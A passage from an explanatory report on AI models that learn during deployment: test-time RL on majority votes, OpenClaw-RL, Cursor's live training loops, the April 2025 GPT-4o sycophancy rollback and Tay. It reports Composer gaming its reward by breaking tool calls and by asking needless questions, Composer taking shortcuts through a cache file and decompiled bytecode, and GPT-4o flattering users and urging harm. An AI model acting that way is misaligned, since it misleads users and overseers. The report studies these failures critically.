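2. A program extracts the final answers *y*₁ to *y*₆₄ and finds the most frequent one, *ŷ*. This is the pseudo-label, an answer that the training treats as correct although nobody has checked it.
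3. Attempt *i* earns a reward *Rᵢ* of 1 if *yᵢ* = *ŷ*, and 0 otherwise.
4. A training rule called GRPO updates the weights, using 32 of the 64 attempts to save computation.

GRPO stands for group relative policy optimisation. It is the rule from the locked-door example with a further division by σ, the standard deviation of the group's rewards (μ is their average):

*Aᵢ* = (*Rᵢ* − μ) / σ.

This advantage applies to every token (a word or piece of a word) in the attempt. Let ρ be a token's probability under the new weights divided by its probability under the old ones. GRPO adjusts the weights to raise the average, over all tokens, of

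min(ρ*Aᵢ*, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × *Aᵢ*).

The clip removes any benefit from moving ρ outside a narrow range around 1, which limits how much a single update changes the model.

The table shows accuracy in percent before and after TTRL. AIME, AMC and MATH-500 are sets of mathematics problems, and AIME is the hardest of the three. GPQA is a set of graduate-level multiple-choice science questions with four options each.

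| Model | AIME 2024 | AMC | MATH-500 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 12.9 → 40.2 | 35.6 → 68.1 | 46.7 → 83.4 | 29.1 → 27.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4.6 → 10.0 | 23.3 → 32.3 | 48.6 → 63.7 | 30.8 → 34.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1-LLaMA-8B | 51.7 → 69.2 | 81.6 → 88.9 | 89.6 → 90.9 | – |
| Mistral-Nemo | 0.8 → 0 | 15.4 → 24.8 | 40.8 → 51.0 | – |

Most of these gains are large, but Qwen2.5-Math-7B got slightly worse on GPQA, and Mistral-Nemo fell from 0.8 percent to zero on AIME. With 30 problems and 16 scored attempts at each, 0.8 percent is about four right answers in 480, so correct answers were too rare for a vote to select them often.

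The setting also differs from everyday use. Zuo and colleagues trained the model on the 30 AIME problems for 80 passes, without the answers, and then tested it on the same 30. In everyday use, an assistant may get a question only once. They leave learning from a continuous stream of new questions to future work.

### What the model learned

Before training, majority voting gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the right answer to 37 percent of AIME problems, while a single attempt succeeded 12.9 percent of the time. Training raised single-attempt accuracy to 40.2 percent. Much of that gain came from the model learning to do in one attempt what it could already do by voting. On AMC, however, a smaller Qwen model finished more than 20 points above its initial majority-vote accuracy, because better attempts produced better votes, which produced better training. Training on one set of problems also improved scores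 on the others, so the model was not just memorising answers.

Some of the improvement probably has little to do with mathematical ability. Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B solved 25.9 percent of the easiest MATH-500 problems and 36.3 percent of those of medium difficulty, whereas a model limited by ability should do better on the easiest. Its responses to the easiest problems averaged 2,339 tokens under a limit of 3,072, so many may have reached the limit before giving an answer. After TTRL, it solved 71.2 percent of the easiest problems, and its responses to them averaged 624 tokens.

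A comparison with another experiment supports this. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested TTRL on a version of this model that its developer had already trained to follow instructions. TTRL raised that version's score on MATH-500 as a whole from 73.2 to 77.9 percent, whereas it raised the raw model's score in the original experiments from 32.7 to 73.0 percent. The raw model's 40-point gain therefore took it to about the score that the other version had already reached through ordinary instruction training.

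### When the majority is wrong

Suppose that the right answer to a problem is 15. Of 64 attempts, 20 answer 15, 28 answer 12, and the other 16 all give different wrong answers. The vote elects 12. Ignoring the cut from 64 attempts to 32, GRPO calculates:

- μ = 28/64 = 0.4375
- σ = √(0.4375 × 0.5625) ≈ 0.496
- for each attempt that answered 12, *A* = (1 − 0.4375)/0.496 ≈ +1.13
- for every other attempt, *A* = (0 − 0.4375)/0.496 ≈ −0.88

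The 20 correct attempts get −0.88, the same as the 16 scattered ones. They would have got +1.48 if the label had been the true answer. The update makes the answer 12 more likely and 15 less likely, so 12 should win the next vote by a wider margin. The rate of agreement rises, as it would if the model were learning the right answer.

Wang and colleagues' analysis shows when this happens. Take a question with only two possible answers, and let *q* be the chance that one attempt is right. Set *B* to 1 if the model's more likely answer is wrong and to 0 if it is right. Let *V* be the chance that, in a vote of *m* attempts, the less likely answer happens to win. Then the chance of a wrong label is

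*U* = *B* + (1 − 2*B*)*V*, where *V* ≤ exp(−2*m*(*q* − ½)²).

With 65 attempts, *V* is below 1 percent whether *q* is 0.7 or 0.3, but the label is almost certainly right in the first case and wrong more than 99 percent of the time in the second. Extra attempts remove the effect of chance but do not correct the model's mistaken preference. In the example with 12 and 15, if the observed shares are the model's true probabilities, a fresh vote of 64 attempts would choose 12 nearly 90 percent of the time, and a vote of 256 would do so about 99 percent of the time. Wang and colleagues conclude that the mistaken preference is generally impossible to identify without outside supervision, because a decisive wrong majority can look as reliable as a right one.

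Zuo and colleagues use what they call the "lucky hit" to explain why TTRL still helped on AIME, where most labels were wrong at first. A wrong attempt should get a reward of 0, and it does even under a wrong label, as long as its answer differs from that label. Qwen2.5-Math-7B's wrong answers on AIME were so scattered that the most frequent answer made up only 16.6 percent of all predictions. As a result, 92 percent of the rewards were correct at the start, even though only 37 percent of the labels were. In the example with 12 and 15, by contrast, only the 16 scattered attempts, or 25 percent, get the correct reward. Multiple-choice questions allow few different wrong answers, which may be why scores on GPQA improved so much less than scores in mathematics.

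The 92 percent figure is less reassuring than it seems, because GRPO doesn't weight all rewards equally. In *What If Consensus Lies?*, Yan, Liang and colleagues (2026) point out that when a share *f* of the attempts gives the winning answer, each of those attempts has an advantage of √((1 − *f*)/*f*), which grows as agreement weakens. If only 10 of 64 attempts give the winning answer, each gets +2.32 and each of the others gets −0.43. When the winning answer is wrong, only wrong attempts get a positive advantage, no matter how many of the zero rewards were correct.

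Long runs can sharply reduce accuracy. Wang and colleagues tested TTRL on 30 combinations of model and benchmark and recorded accuracy at the end of training, since an operator without an answer key could not identify the best point to stop. Training collapsed in three of the 30. In another run, which they did not count as a collapse, Qwen2.5-1.5B's accuracy on a set of mathematics questions fell from 39.5 to 10.9 percent. Yan and colleagues found a less visible problem, which is that TTRL can narrow the range of answers a model can reach. After TTRL on AIME 2025 problems, Qwen2.5-3B's single-attempt success rate on AMC problems rose from 23.2 to 27.3 percent, but the share it solved at least once in 16 attempts fell from 67.5 to 54.2 percent.

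### Repairing the vote

Yan and colleagues' method, SCRL, rewards the top answer only if it has at least 37.5 percent of the votes and leads the runner-up by more than 12.5 percentage points. In the example, 12 has 43.75 percent and leads by exactly 12.5 points, so SCRL rewards no answer. If one of the scattered votes had gone to 12 instead, SCRL would have rewarded this wrong answer. SCRL also penalises answers that are both rare and produced with above-average uncertainty. This penalty would not apply to the 20 correct attempts in the example.

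With 32 votes per question, Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 26.9 percent on AIME 2025 when trained with SCRL, compared with 16.8 percent with TTRL. SCRL did worse than TTRL with Qwen2.5-3B on Minerva, a set of physics-based problems. Yan and colleagues think the small model's answers varied so much that SCRL kept abstaining, which left too little to learn from.

Du, Huang and Li (2026), in *Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, reward every answer according to its share of the votes, adjusted for the model's uncertainty. They add a bonus for less common answers that the model produced confidently, and they discard very rare ones. In the example, with equal uncertainty and without the bonus or the discarding, the advantages would be +0.86 for 12, +0.12 for 15 and −1.64 for the scattered answers. The right answer, 15, is no longer penalized, but the wrong answer,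 12, still gains more. On AIME 2024, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B reached 19.8 percent with this method and 15.8 percent with TTRL. The derivation assumes that more frequent answers are more likely to be right, which is false when the majority is wrong.

Wang and colleagues aim only at the bad luck in voting, since they consider the mistaken preference out of reach. Their method trains on pairs of attempts, one that agrees with the chosen answer and one that doesn't, and updates more cautiously when the vote was weak. It matched or beat the best of three rival methods in 24 of the 30 combinations. (The 24 include two in which every method collapsed, theirs among them.)

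Test-time policy optimisation, or TTPO, starts from the observation behind the lucky hit. Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *TTPO*, found that for Qwen3-1.7B on AIME 2026 the vote was wrong on about 85 percent of problems, yet about 79 percent of the attempts that disagreed with a wrong vote were wrong as well. Penalising disagreement was therefore usually correct, while training towards the elected answer usually was not. TTPO handles the two groups separately:

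- Attempts that disagree with the vote get a GRPO penalty, restricted to the half of their tokens where the model was most confidently doing something unlikely.
- Attempts that agree with the vote get no reward. The original model, in the mode where it reasons at length and with the elected answer in its prompt, acts as a teacher, and training moves the learner's token probabilities towards the teacher's.

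This raised Qwen3-1.7B's average on three competition sets from 38.0 to 45.2 percent, compared with 40.2 for TTRL. These are the best scores from any saved checkpoint, and selecting that checkpoint requires an answer key. The vote may also have contributed little to the gain. In a related experiment with ordinary training problems, the untrained model scored 37.8 percent on AIME 2026. TTPO reached 46.5 percent when the teacher's prompt included the answer chosen by the vote and 45.8 when it included no answer, so nearly all the gain came from imitating the model's own longer reasoning.

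TTPO's observation does not hold for every problem. In the example with 12 and 15, 20 of the 36 attempts that disagree with the vote are right, so a penalty on disagreement would mostly penalize correct attempts. The four repairs make better use of the votes and help most when wrong answers are scattered. None of them adds evidence from outside the model, so training can still reinforce a wrong answer that the model gives consistently and confidently.

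### Scoring actions instead of answers

Voting needs answers that a program can compare. An agent booking a flight may reach the same result through different clicks, so there are often no matching answers to count. In *Learning Simple Test-Time Environments for LLM Web Agents*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) had the model judge its own steps instead. Their agent picks a small sub-goal, copies the relevant part of the web page, and proposes an action. The same model then scores all three, and training uses these scores as rewards.

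On WebArena, the set of working websites from the JitRL experiments, Qwen3-8B's success rate rose from 12.1 to 21.0 percent with self-scoring on page extracts. TTRL reached 13.5 percent and self-scoring on whole pages reached 12.5, so the model's judgement became useful only when it had to assess an extract. Surprisingly, training on true rewards reached only 14.8 percent, but the self-scoring agent that reached 21.0 also worked from extracts during the test, so the difference can't be credited to the training signal alone. A model that misreads a page when it acts may also misread it in the same way when it scores the action.

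### Training on the task in progress

In long tasks, agents often revisit places they have already searched and repeat commands that have failed. Agentic test-time training (aTTT), described in *No Time Like the Present* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026), is meant to correct this by changing the weights during the task. Every five steps, the system trains the model to predict the agent's latest message, the latest observation or a short summary of progress. This training uses no reward. The changes go into an adapter, a small set of extra weights on top of the frozen ones, and the system resets the adapter when the task ends. Because nothing lasts beyond the task, aTTT does not make a learning agent under this report's definition.

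The obvious danger is a loop. The agent writes some text, trains on it, becomes more likely to write it again, and then trains on the repetition. Wang and colleagues found that failed attempts showed an early and lasting rise in repeated text. Their remedy gives each token a weight in the training loss of

*w* = max(0.05, 1/(1 + *f*)),

where *f* is the largest number of times that any three-token phrase containing it has appeared in earlier training text. New material has a weight of 1, and a phrase that has appeared three times before has a weight of 0.25.

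On ALFWorld, a set of 140 household tasks in text form, aTTT raised Qwen3.5-9B's success rate from 50.7 to 55.7 percent, or to 53.1 percent without the weighting. On software repairs from SWE-bench Lite, the larger Qwen3.5-27B improved from 57.8 to 62.7 percent. The gains were small for models too weak to do the tasks and for a strong model on short tasks, which fits the researchers' view that aTTT preserves skills more than it teaches them. The weighting also limited how far the adapted model's policy drifted from the original. In failed tasks, the divergence between the two (*D* in the JitRL formula) stayed below 0.5 with the weighting but rose above 2.0 without it.

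Placing the progress summaries in the prompt instead gave a success rate of 49.3 percent, compared with 54.3 percent when the model trained on the same summaries. In the text games, by contrast, agents learned faster from memory than from weight updates. But those agents remembered earlier attempts, while here the model had to attend to the summary alongside a long transcript that already contained the same events.

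### Learning from the next message

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) introduced OpenClaw-RL, which builds its rewards from reactions to the model's responses. For example, a user's reply of "no, shorter" shows both that the last response failed and how to improve it, and a program's error message can do the same. They connected OpenClaw-RL to OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant that runs on the user's computer. The model runs on a server, which answers requests, scores past responses and updates the weights in parallel, so the user never waits for training.

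A scoring model scores each response using the user message or tool output that follows it. Each vote is +1 if the response seems to have met the user's intent, −1 if not and 0 if the evidence is unclear, and the majority of several votes becomes the reward. Because the user sees only one response, GRPO has no group to compare it with, so the reward itself serves as the advantage.

The scoring model also decides whether the reaction contains a useful correction. If so, it writes a hint of one to three sentences, such as "write the solution as plain prose, without bold text or lists". The system adds the hint to the original prompt and has the same model work out how likely each token of the old response would have been with the hint in view. This hint-conditioned model is the teacher, and training moves the model without the hint towards it. The total loss is

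*L* = *L*(votes) + *L*(hints),

with equal weight on both parts by default. If there is no hint, the second part is zero.

For the second part, the system looks at the model's four most likely tokens at each position in the response. Each token *v* gets the advantage

*A*(*v*) = *w*(*v*) × clip(log *p*(teacher) − log *p*(model), −1, +1),

where *w*(*v*) is the model's own probability for the token, rescaled so that the four sum to 1. To keep the arithmetic short, take two tokens with invented probabilities. The model is about to open its answer with a bold heading (0.6) or the word "The" (0.3), and with the hint these become 0.05 and 0.7. The differences in log probability are −2.48 and +0.85. The clip cuts the first to −1, and after weighting the advantages are −0.67 for the bold heading and +0.28 for "The".

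Without the clip, a few tokens to which the teacher and model assign very different probabilities could dominate an update. In a separate tool-use experiment, responses grew steadily longer during training without the clip, and by the end half of them hit the length limit, compared with a fifth with the clip. The system also writes three candidate hints and keeps the one whose likely tokens overlap most with the model's own, which favours small corrections.

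### Ten sessions with three simulated users

The users in the main experiment were language models. Qwen3-32B played a student doing homework, a teaching assistant grading it and a teacher writing comments on it, all based on primary-school word problems. The assistant was Qwen3-4B, a much smaller model. Each simulated user had one preference:

- The student disliked bold text, numbered lists and boxed answers.
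- The teaching assistant wanted grading comments of at least 100 tokens.
- The teacher wanted warm phrases such as "well done!"

The first message of a session never mentioned the preference. The test counted how many sessions passed before the assistant's first reply satisfied the user three sessions in a row. Mem0 and Cognee, the comparison systems in the table, store information about the user as memory and do not change the weights. The figures are averages over the three users and five runs, and lower is better.

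| Method | One model shared by all three users | A separate model for each user |
|---|---|---|
| Votes and hints | 10.3 | 15.0 |
| Votes only | 14.1 | 21.1 |
| Hints only | 29.7 | 29.4 |
| Mem0 | 14.5 | 15.1 |
| Cognee | 14.9 | 15.1 |

The paper's headline figure of 10.3 sessions depends on three people training one model together. For a personal assistant that learns from one person, OpenClaw-RL only tied with the memory methods. It was faster for the teaching assistant and the teacher but slower for the student, taking 19.2 sessions compared with 13.4 for Mem0. OpenClaw-RL adds no text to later prompts, but the user cannot delete a preference from the weights as they could from Mem0's store.

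### What the student rewarded

The paper describes the student as someone who uses the assistant for homework while trying not to appear to rely on AI. But the instructions printed in its appendix describe a confused student who wants to learn the method, and they forbid asking the assistant to hide its help or make the work look like the student's own. Whichever version produced the results, after training the assistant stopped giving a final answer in bold and instead worked through the sum in a plain paragraph that a student might have written.

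The scoring model rates whether a response gave the user what they wanted, and its instructions don't cover whether the user should have it. A pupil who wants to deceive a teacher would send the same corrections, and produce the same rewards, as one who dislikes bullet points. Once training has worked, the assistant writes in the style the pupil requested by default, without being asked. In the shared version, that default is stored in the same weights that serve the teacher who reads the homework.

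The other two preferences have a similar weakness. A comment can exceed 100 tokens without being more accurate, and it can include "well done!" when the work is poor. In one printed example, the assistant's comment on a correct solution went from just stating the answer to several sentences of praise with emojis and "Brilliant work!" The student had earned some praise, but the success test checked for warmth, not whether the praise was deserved.

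Tool outputs carry a more serious risk. The scoring instructions call for a positive score whenever a tool returns a successful output without an error, because they take this as a sign that the action worked. A command that deletes the wrong folder usually runs without an error, so it would get +1. The user's complaint would count against a later response.

### What simulated users leave untested

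Qwen3-32B gave unusually good feedback. It applied one fixed preference, flagged every violation, and requested rewrites until the response complied. Real people overlook mistakes, say thanks out of politeness, change their minds, or give up and do the job themselves. The scoring instructions count any request for a change as a failure of the previous response, so a good response would be marked as a failure if the user simply had a new idea.

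The simulated users also could not be harmed by wrong answers or bad advice, so none came back later to complain. The experiment ran for at most 72 sessions and tested only whether the assistant had learned the preference. It did not test whether the assistant got worse at other tasks, or whether it still refused harmful requests, which models can do less reliably after self-training. Wang and colleagues leave two problems open. Misleading or malicious feedback could corrupt the model, and a model trained on one person's conversations may contain private information that an attacker could extract.

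## Products that learn from their users

A company with a product in daily use can record whether people keep what the model produces and train on that, instead of simulating users. The best-documented case is Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI models, whose staff have described two training loops that use customers' reactions. Their accounts are short blog posts by the people who built the loops, but they give some detail about what went wrong.

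### Learning when to show nothing

Cursor Tab, the code-completion product mentioned earlier, predicts a programmer's next change and shows it as a suggestion. It handles over 400 million requests a day. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain its reward with a simplified example. An accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If *p* is the chance that the programmer accepts, showing the suggestion earns on average

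0.75*p* − 0.25(1 − *p*) = *p* − 0.25.

This is positive only when *p* is above 25 percent, so a model that maximises the reward makes no suggestion below that level. The real reward also depends on the size of the suggestion and on jumps to other places in the code.

The training rule needs data from the version it is updating, so after each update Cursor has to release the new version to customers and collect their reactions before it can train the next one. In September 2025, Cursor said that releasing a version and collecting the data for the next step took 1.5 to 2 hours in total.

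The resulting model made 21 percent fewer suggestions, and programmers accepted them at a 28 percent higher rate. If both figures are relative changes, the number of accepted suggestions rose by only about 1 percent (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01), so nearly all the improvement came from showing programmers fewer suggestions they would have rejected.

### A new Composer every five hours

Composer is Cursor's model for longer jobs, in which an agent reads files, runs commands and edits code. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes two phases of training for that release: further training to improve the model's knowledge of code, then large-scale reinforcement learning. The reinforcement learning mostly happens in simulated coding environments, which imitate a computer much better than the person using it. Federico Cassano of Cursor says in Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer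 on Fireworks* that the model can sometimes tell that an environment is fake.

Real work avoids both problems. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, described the following cycle in March 2026:

1. Customers use the current version, and the editor records how they respond.
2. Cursor collects billions of tokens from these interactions and turns the responses into rewards.
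3. Training adjusts all the model's weights to raise the reward.
4. Cursor runs the new version through its test suites, including CursorBench, its own benchmark of real software engineering, and looks for significant regressions.
5. If the results are good, the new version goes to customers and the cycle begins again.

The cycle takes about five hours, so Cursor can replace the model several times a day. Each version's weights stay fixed while it serves customers, but the product still learns from use, and what it learns from one customer reaches others. The short cycle matters because it means nearly all the data come from the version being trained. Jackson and colleagues warn that training on older data would raise the risk of pushing a behaviour past the point where it helps.

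Cursor reports the results of an A/B test of Composer 1.5, in which different customers got different versions. The test ran in Auto, the setting in which Cursor picks the model.

| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| Agent's edits that stay in the code | +2.28% |
| Dissatisfied follow-up messages | −3.13% |
| Waiting time | −10.3% |

All three changes are in the right direction, but the first two are small. If 20 percent of customers' follow-ups had expressed dissatisfaction before, a relative fall of 3.13 percent would leave 19.4 percent. The post gives no starting rates, number of customers, length of test or margin of error. Nobody outside Cursor can repeat the experiment, because the conversations, the reward function and the intermediate versions are private.

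Cursor also chose which measures to publish, and none directly measures whether the code was correct or secure. An edit that introduces a security flaw stays in the code and counts towards the +2.28 percent until somebody notices the flaw. Rare faults are even harder to see in averages. At Tab's volume, a fault in one request in a million would occur 400 times a day without visibly changing the acceptance rate.

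### Two ways to avoid a penalty

Jackson and colleagues report two cases of reward hacking, in which Composer raised its measured reward without serving customers better. The first involved tool calls that the agent wrote incorrectly, so that the tool couldn't run. Cursor originally discarded such examples from training, which looks like harmless data cleaning.

Suppose a completed task earns +1 and a failed one −1 (the numbers are invented). A valid attempt then averages +0.6 on an easy task that Composer completes four times in five, and −0.6 on a hard task that it completes once in five. A broken call earns 0 on either task, because the example never reaches training. Breaking the call therefore earns more than a valid attempt only on the hard task, and Composer learned to do it on tasks where it was likely to fail.

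Jackson and colleagues write that Composer "figured out" this trick and broke the calls deliberately, but ordinary training could produce the same pattern without any planning by the model. Each time a valid attempt fails, training lowers the probability of similar attempts on similar tasks. Because the probabilities of all actions add up to one, broken calls become more likely even though training never rewards them. Cursor fixed the fault by counting broken calls as negative examples.

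In the second hack, Composer learned to put off risky edits by asking the customer questions. This was subtler than the first because Cursor wants Composer to ask when a request is ambiguous. Part of Composer's reward depended on the edits it made, so asking a question avoided the penalty for a bad edit. For example, if an edit earns +1 when the customer keeps it and −1 when the customer rejects it, and a question earns 0, the agent scores higher by asking whenever its edit is more likely to be rejected than kept. Because of a quirk in the reward function, the incentive to hold back never reversed, and Composer's rate of editing would have fallen steeply if Cursor had not intervened.

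Tab also earns zero for doing nothing. That rule works for Tab because silence barely inconveniences the programmer, but a customer who asks an agent to change code and gets a string of questions has lost time. In the invented example, a penalty of 0.2 for each question would make the agent edit whenever its chance of success exceeded 40 percent, instead of 50. Cursor changed its reward function and says the behaviour stabilised, but it has not published the formula.

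### Customers as a check on cheating

Cursor accepts that live training gives a model more to exploit, since every step from data collection to reward calculation can contain a fault. But it argues that cheating is also easier to catch, because customers are trying to get something done and will object, whereas in a simulation a model that cheats just gets a higher score. On this view, if the reward captures what customers want, raising it makes the model better by definition, and each hack reveals a fault that Cursor can fix.

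This argument has some merit for failures that people notice quickly. Users usually react within an hour of Composer suggesting an edit, and a programmer whose code no longer runs will complain. But the argument holds only if the reward reflects what customers want, and in both reported hacks it did not. Because of the broken calls, training excluded many of the cases in which customers had most reason to be unhappy.

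It is also unclear whether customers exposed the cheating. Jackson and colleagues say Cursor caught the excessive questions through monitoring, and they don't explain how it found the broken calls. Monitoring can also catch cheating in simulations, where there are no customers. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* (May 2026) describes exercises in which the model had to rebuild a deleted feature. In one exercise, the model recovered a deleted function's signature from a leftover cache file, and in another it decompiled Java bytecode to reconstruct a third-party programming interface. Cursor's monitoring tools found both shortcuts.

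Cursor expects feedback to become rarer but clearer as agents work for hours on their own, because customers will judge a finished result instead of a single edit. This feedback may give better rewards for the visible result. But customers will be less able to tell which of several hundred actions was wrong, and more likely to approve a result without seeing how the agent produced it.

### An update that users liked

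Programmers usually benefit from code that works, but people in ordinary conversation may reward an answer that harms them. The clearest example is OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o, then a main model behind ChatGPT, which the company later withdrew. OpenAI had trained the update by reinforcement learning with several reward signals, including a new one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The update also included fresher data and changes to memory.

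The new version was sycophantic, meaning it flattered people and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI says in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the model also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* describes a test, first reported by Bloomberg, in which a user pretending to have an eating disorder asked ChatGPT for affirmations and received lines celebrating hunger.

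Before the release, some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI's automated tests looked good and the small group of people who tried the model in an A/B test seemed to like it. No pre-release test measured sycophancy specifically. OpenAI went ahead because of the positive signals from users, a decision it later described as "the wrong call." The rollout finished on Friday, April 25. By Sunday the problem was clear, and OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

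OpenAI's early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial on its own, but together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. User ratings probably amplified the shift, since they can favour agreeable answers. OpenAI did not publish an experiment that separated the effect of the ratings from that of the other changes. Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher quoted in *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, thought that using thumbs-up data at all was risky because nobody understands all the ways it can go wrong.

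The episode weakens Cursor's argument considerably. The A/B test was meant to find out whether people liked the model, and it showed that they did. But a user who is praised for a bad plan may take months to find out that it was bad, and may never connect the result with the chatbot, whereas a user whose code crashes finds out the same day. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement on the episode, OpenAI said it had given too much weight to short-term feedback.

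According to the same statement, 500 million people a week were using ChatGPT. If the model had given dangerous encouragement to one user in 10,000, it would have affected 50,000 people a week, but a trial with 10,000 users would have contained about one such case. Harm can also be concentrated in particular subjects. In 2026 Anthropic looked for sycophancy in conversations where people asked Claude for personal guidance. The overall rate was 9 percent, but it was 38 percent in conversations about spirituality and 25 percent in those about relationships, according to results quoted by the programmer Simon Willison.

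Companies have since added tests for sycophancy. OpenAI promised to include it in its pre-release checks and to let concerns about behaviour block a launch even when A/B results are good. Anthropic published results for Claude Sonnet 5.5 from about 4,100 simulated sessions, in which another AI model checked for eight kinds of misleading behaviour, including flattery. Such tests address the failure OpenAI missed, but companies can only write tests for failures they have thought of.

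OpenAI trained the new version of GPT-4o before releasing it, and unlike with Composer, people's conversations during those few days did not alter the model's weights. The episode is therefore direct evidence about using approval as a reward, but only indirect evidence about rapid updating. In a five-hour update loop, the same reward could shift behavior gradually over many versions. If each of 30 versions were 1 percent less willing to disagree with users than the one before, that willingness would fall by 26 percent in total, and a test that compared each version only with its predecessor might never detect the decline.

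### Tay

People often cite Microsoft's Tay as an early example of an AI system that users corrupted. Microsoft released the chatbot on Twitter in March 2016 with the persona of a young American woman. According to eWeek's *Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants*, Tay began parroting users within hours and then produced racially and politically charged posts of its own. A Microsoft spokesperson blamed a coordinated effort by some users to abuse its "commenting skills."

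Tay is weaker evidence about learning than its reputation suggests. A program that repeats what people tell it to can produce offensive posts without learning anything, and Microsoft's explanation points to abuse of a feature but doesn't identify any change in the model's weights. Tay also differs from the other cases because people attacked it deliberately, while Cursor's customers and ChatGPT's users were using the products normally.

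| System | What users supplied | What changed | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cursor Tab | Accepted and rejected suggestions | The model's weights | Every 1.5 to 2 hours |
| Composer | Reactions to the agent's work | All the model's weights | As often as every five hours |
| GPT-4o, April 2025 | Ratings, as one of several reward signals | The weights of a new version, before release | One rollout over two days |
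| Tay | Public messages, including coordinated abuse | Its replies, by an unspecified mechanism | Within hours |

### What assistants keep between sessions

Most assistants that seem to know their users rely on memory. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* explains that Claude stores information from chats in a separate database and consults it when needed. This is memory injection, the same method used in the game experiments, but the stored information is about a person rather than a route through *Zork*.

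OpenAI investigated the GPT-4o update and found that a user's stored memories made sycophancy worse in some cases, although it had no evidence that memory increased sycophancy broadly. A model that had passed every test could still be sycophantic with a particular user, because the testers did not have that user's memories in the prompt.

For agents, companies are extending what persists. OpenAI's Agents API, a service on which other developers build agents, entered public beta in September 2026. OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026) lists its features:

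- Sessions last, so an agent can continue earlier work.
- The service compacts the context, shortening the record of a long session so that work can go on. Since October 30 it has done this in the background by default.
- Developers can retrieve the messages and tool calls from any single turn of the main agent, and they can replace the tools in an existing session.
- If a developer enables it, the agent can schedule its own follow-up tasks in the same session.

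The developer therefore has a fairly detailed record of what the agent did and some control over what it can do next. The end user's access depends on what the developer chooses to show. Compaction makes the agent harder to review, because after a few weeks the agent is working from a shortened version of the record, and an error or omission in that version can affect everything that follows.

Cursor went further in the same month with an agent that coordinates a large piece of software work, which Robbins and Lindh describe in *Introducing Projects*. The agent maintains context for months, delegates tasks to thousands of subagents (agents working under it) and carries out recurring jobs without a prompt. Because the agents share context, they don't each have to discover details such as how a company names its files. But a mistaken entry in the coordinator's context could also reach many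 agents before anyone reads it. Unlike a personal assistant's memory, which mostly affects one user, a project's memory affects everyone who depends on the code.

### How far continuous updating has spread

No leading AI laboratory is publicly known to have continuously updated the weights of a general-purpose model from live use. Transformer states that, as a general rule, developers freeze a frontier model's weights once they release it. The laboratories' documents from late 2026 mostly fit this rule, though how fixed a model is varies somewhat.

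Anthropic makes the firmest commitment. Its *Model IDs and versioning* tells developers that each model name refers to one fixed version, whose weights and configuration Anthropic does not update. An improved version gets a new name. Anthropic can still change the systems around the model, including safety classifiers and the software that selects each word from the model's probabilities, and it warns that these changes occasionally cause minor differences in behaviour.

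OpenAI offers models under fixed names and also under the name "chat-latest", which points to the newest model in ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Chat Latest* warns developers that the underlying version "will be regularly updated", and OpenAI recommends its fixed-name models for production use. OpenAI released "chat-latest" on May 28, 2026 and replaced the underlying version on June 24, August 6 and October 7. The gaps were 27, 43 and 62 days, so these were separate releases. A loop that released a version every five hours could have produced more than 600 over the same period.

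A model's behavior can change without any learning, even when its name stays the same. In September 2026 OpenAI fixed an image-processing bug that had made GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna worse at understanding pictures, and advised affected developers to rerun their evaluations.

SpaceXAI, which develops Grok, follows the usual pattern of named releases. *Introducing Grok 4.6* (2026) describes training on curated text, examples generated by the previous model and a wide range of agent tasks, and mentions no rewards from live users. None of these company documents covers Google's Gemini models, so the only evidence on them here is Transformer's general statement.

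The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* distinguishes this pattern of periodic new versions from a system whose weights keep changing as users accept, reject and correct its work. Cursor falls between the two because its model's weights closely follow users' live reactions but change in steps, and each new version has to pass a set of tests before customers get it.

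Gradient Flow's *Why do our AI models stop learning the second we deploy them?* gives a plausible reason why so few companies have gone even that far. A company needs good answers on issues such as data quality, privacy, forgetting, deliberate poisoning and rollback before it lets a released model alter itself routinely. Gradient Flow guesses that weight updates will first be adopted in high-volume, valuable work with clear feedback, a description that fits code editing well.

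It is uncertain whether Composer still learns this way. SpaceX completed its purchase of Cursor in August 2026, and Cursor presented Grok 4.6 as an early result of their joint work. By November, Cursor's home page, *AI Coding Agent for Building Ambitious Software*, listed Grok under "Models" in the main menu. The announcements of Composer 2.5 and Grok 4.6 do not mention the live loop, so the firm evidence for it dates from March 2026.

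## Safety tests before and after learning

Laboratory experiments can isolate the effect of learning better than the product cases. Researchers give an agent a fixed set of harmful requests, let it learn from other tasks, and then repeat the requests. They usually report the refusal rate, which is the share of requests the agent declines, or the attack success rate, which is the share it carries out. (Despite the name, many of these tests just ask the agent directly.) In most of these experiments, agents became less safe, often after learning only from harmless tasks. The size of the effect varied widely, and in a few experiments safety held steady or improved.

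### Two hundred steps of self-training

In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) use "misevolution" to mean harmful changes that come from an agent's own learning. They looked for these changes in the model's weights, its memory, its tools, and the workflow that links its steps.

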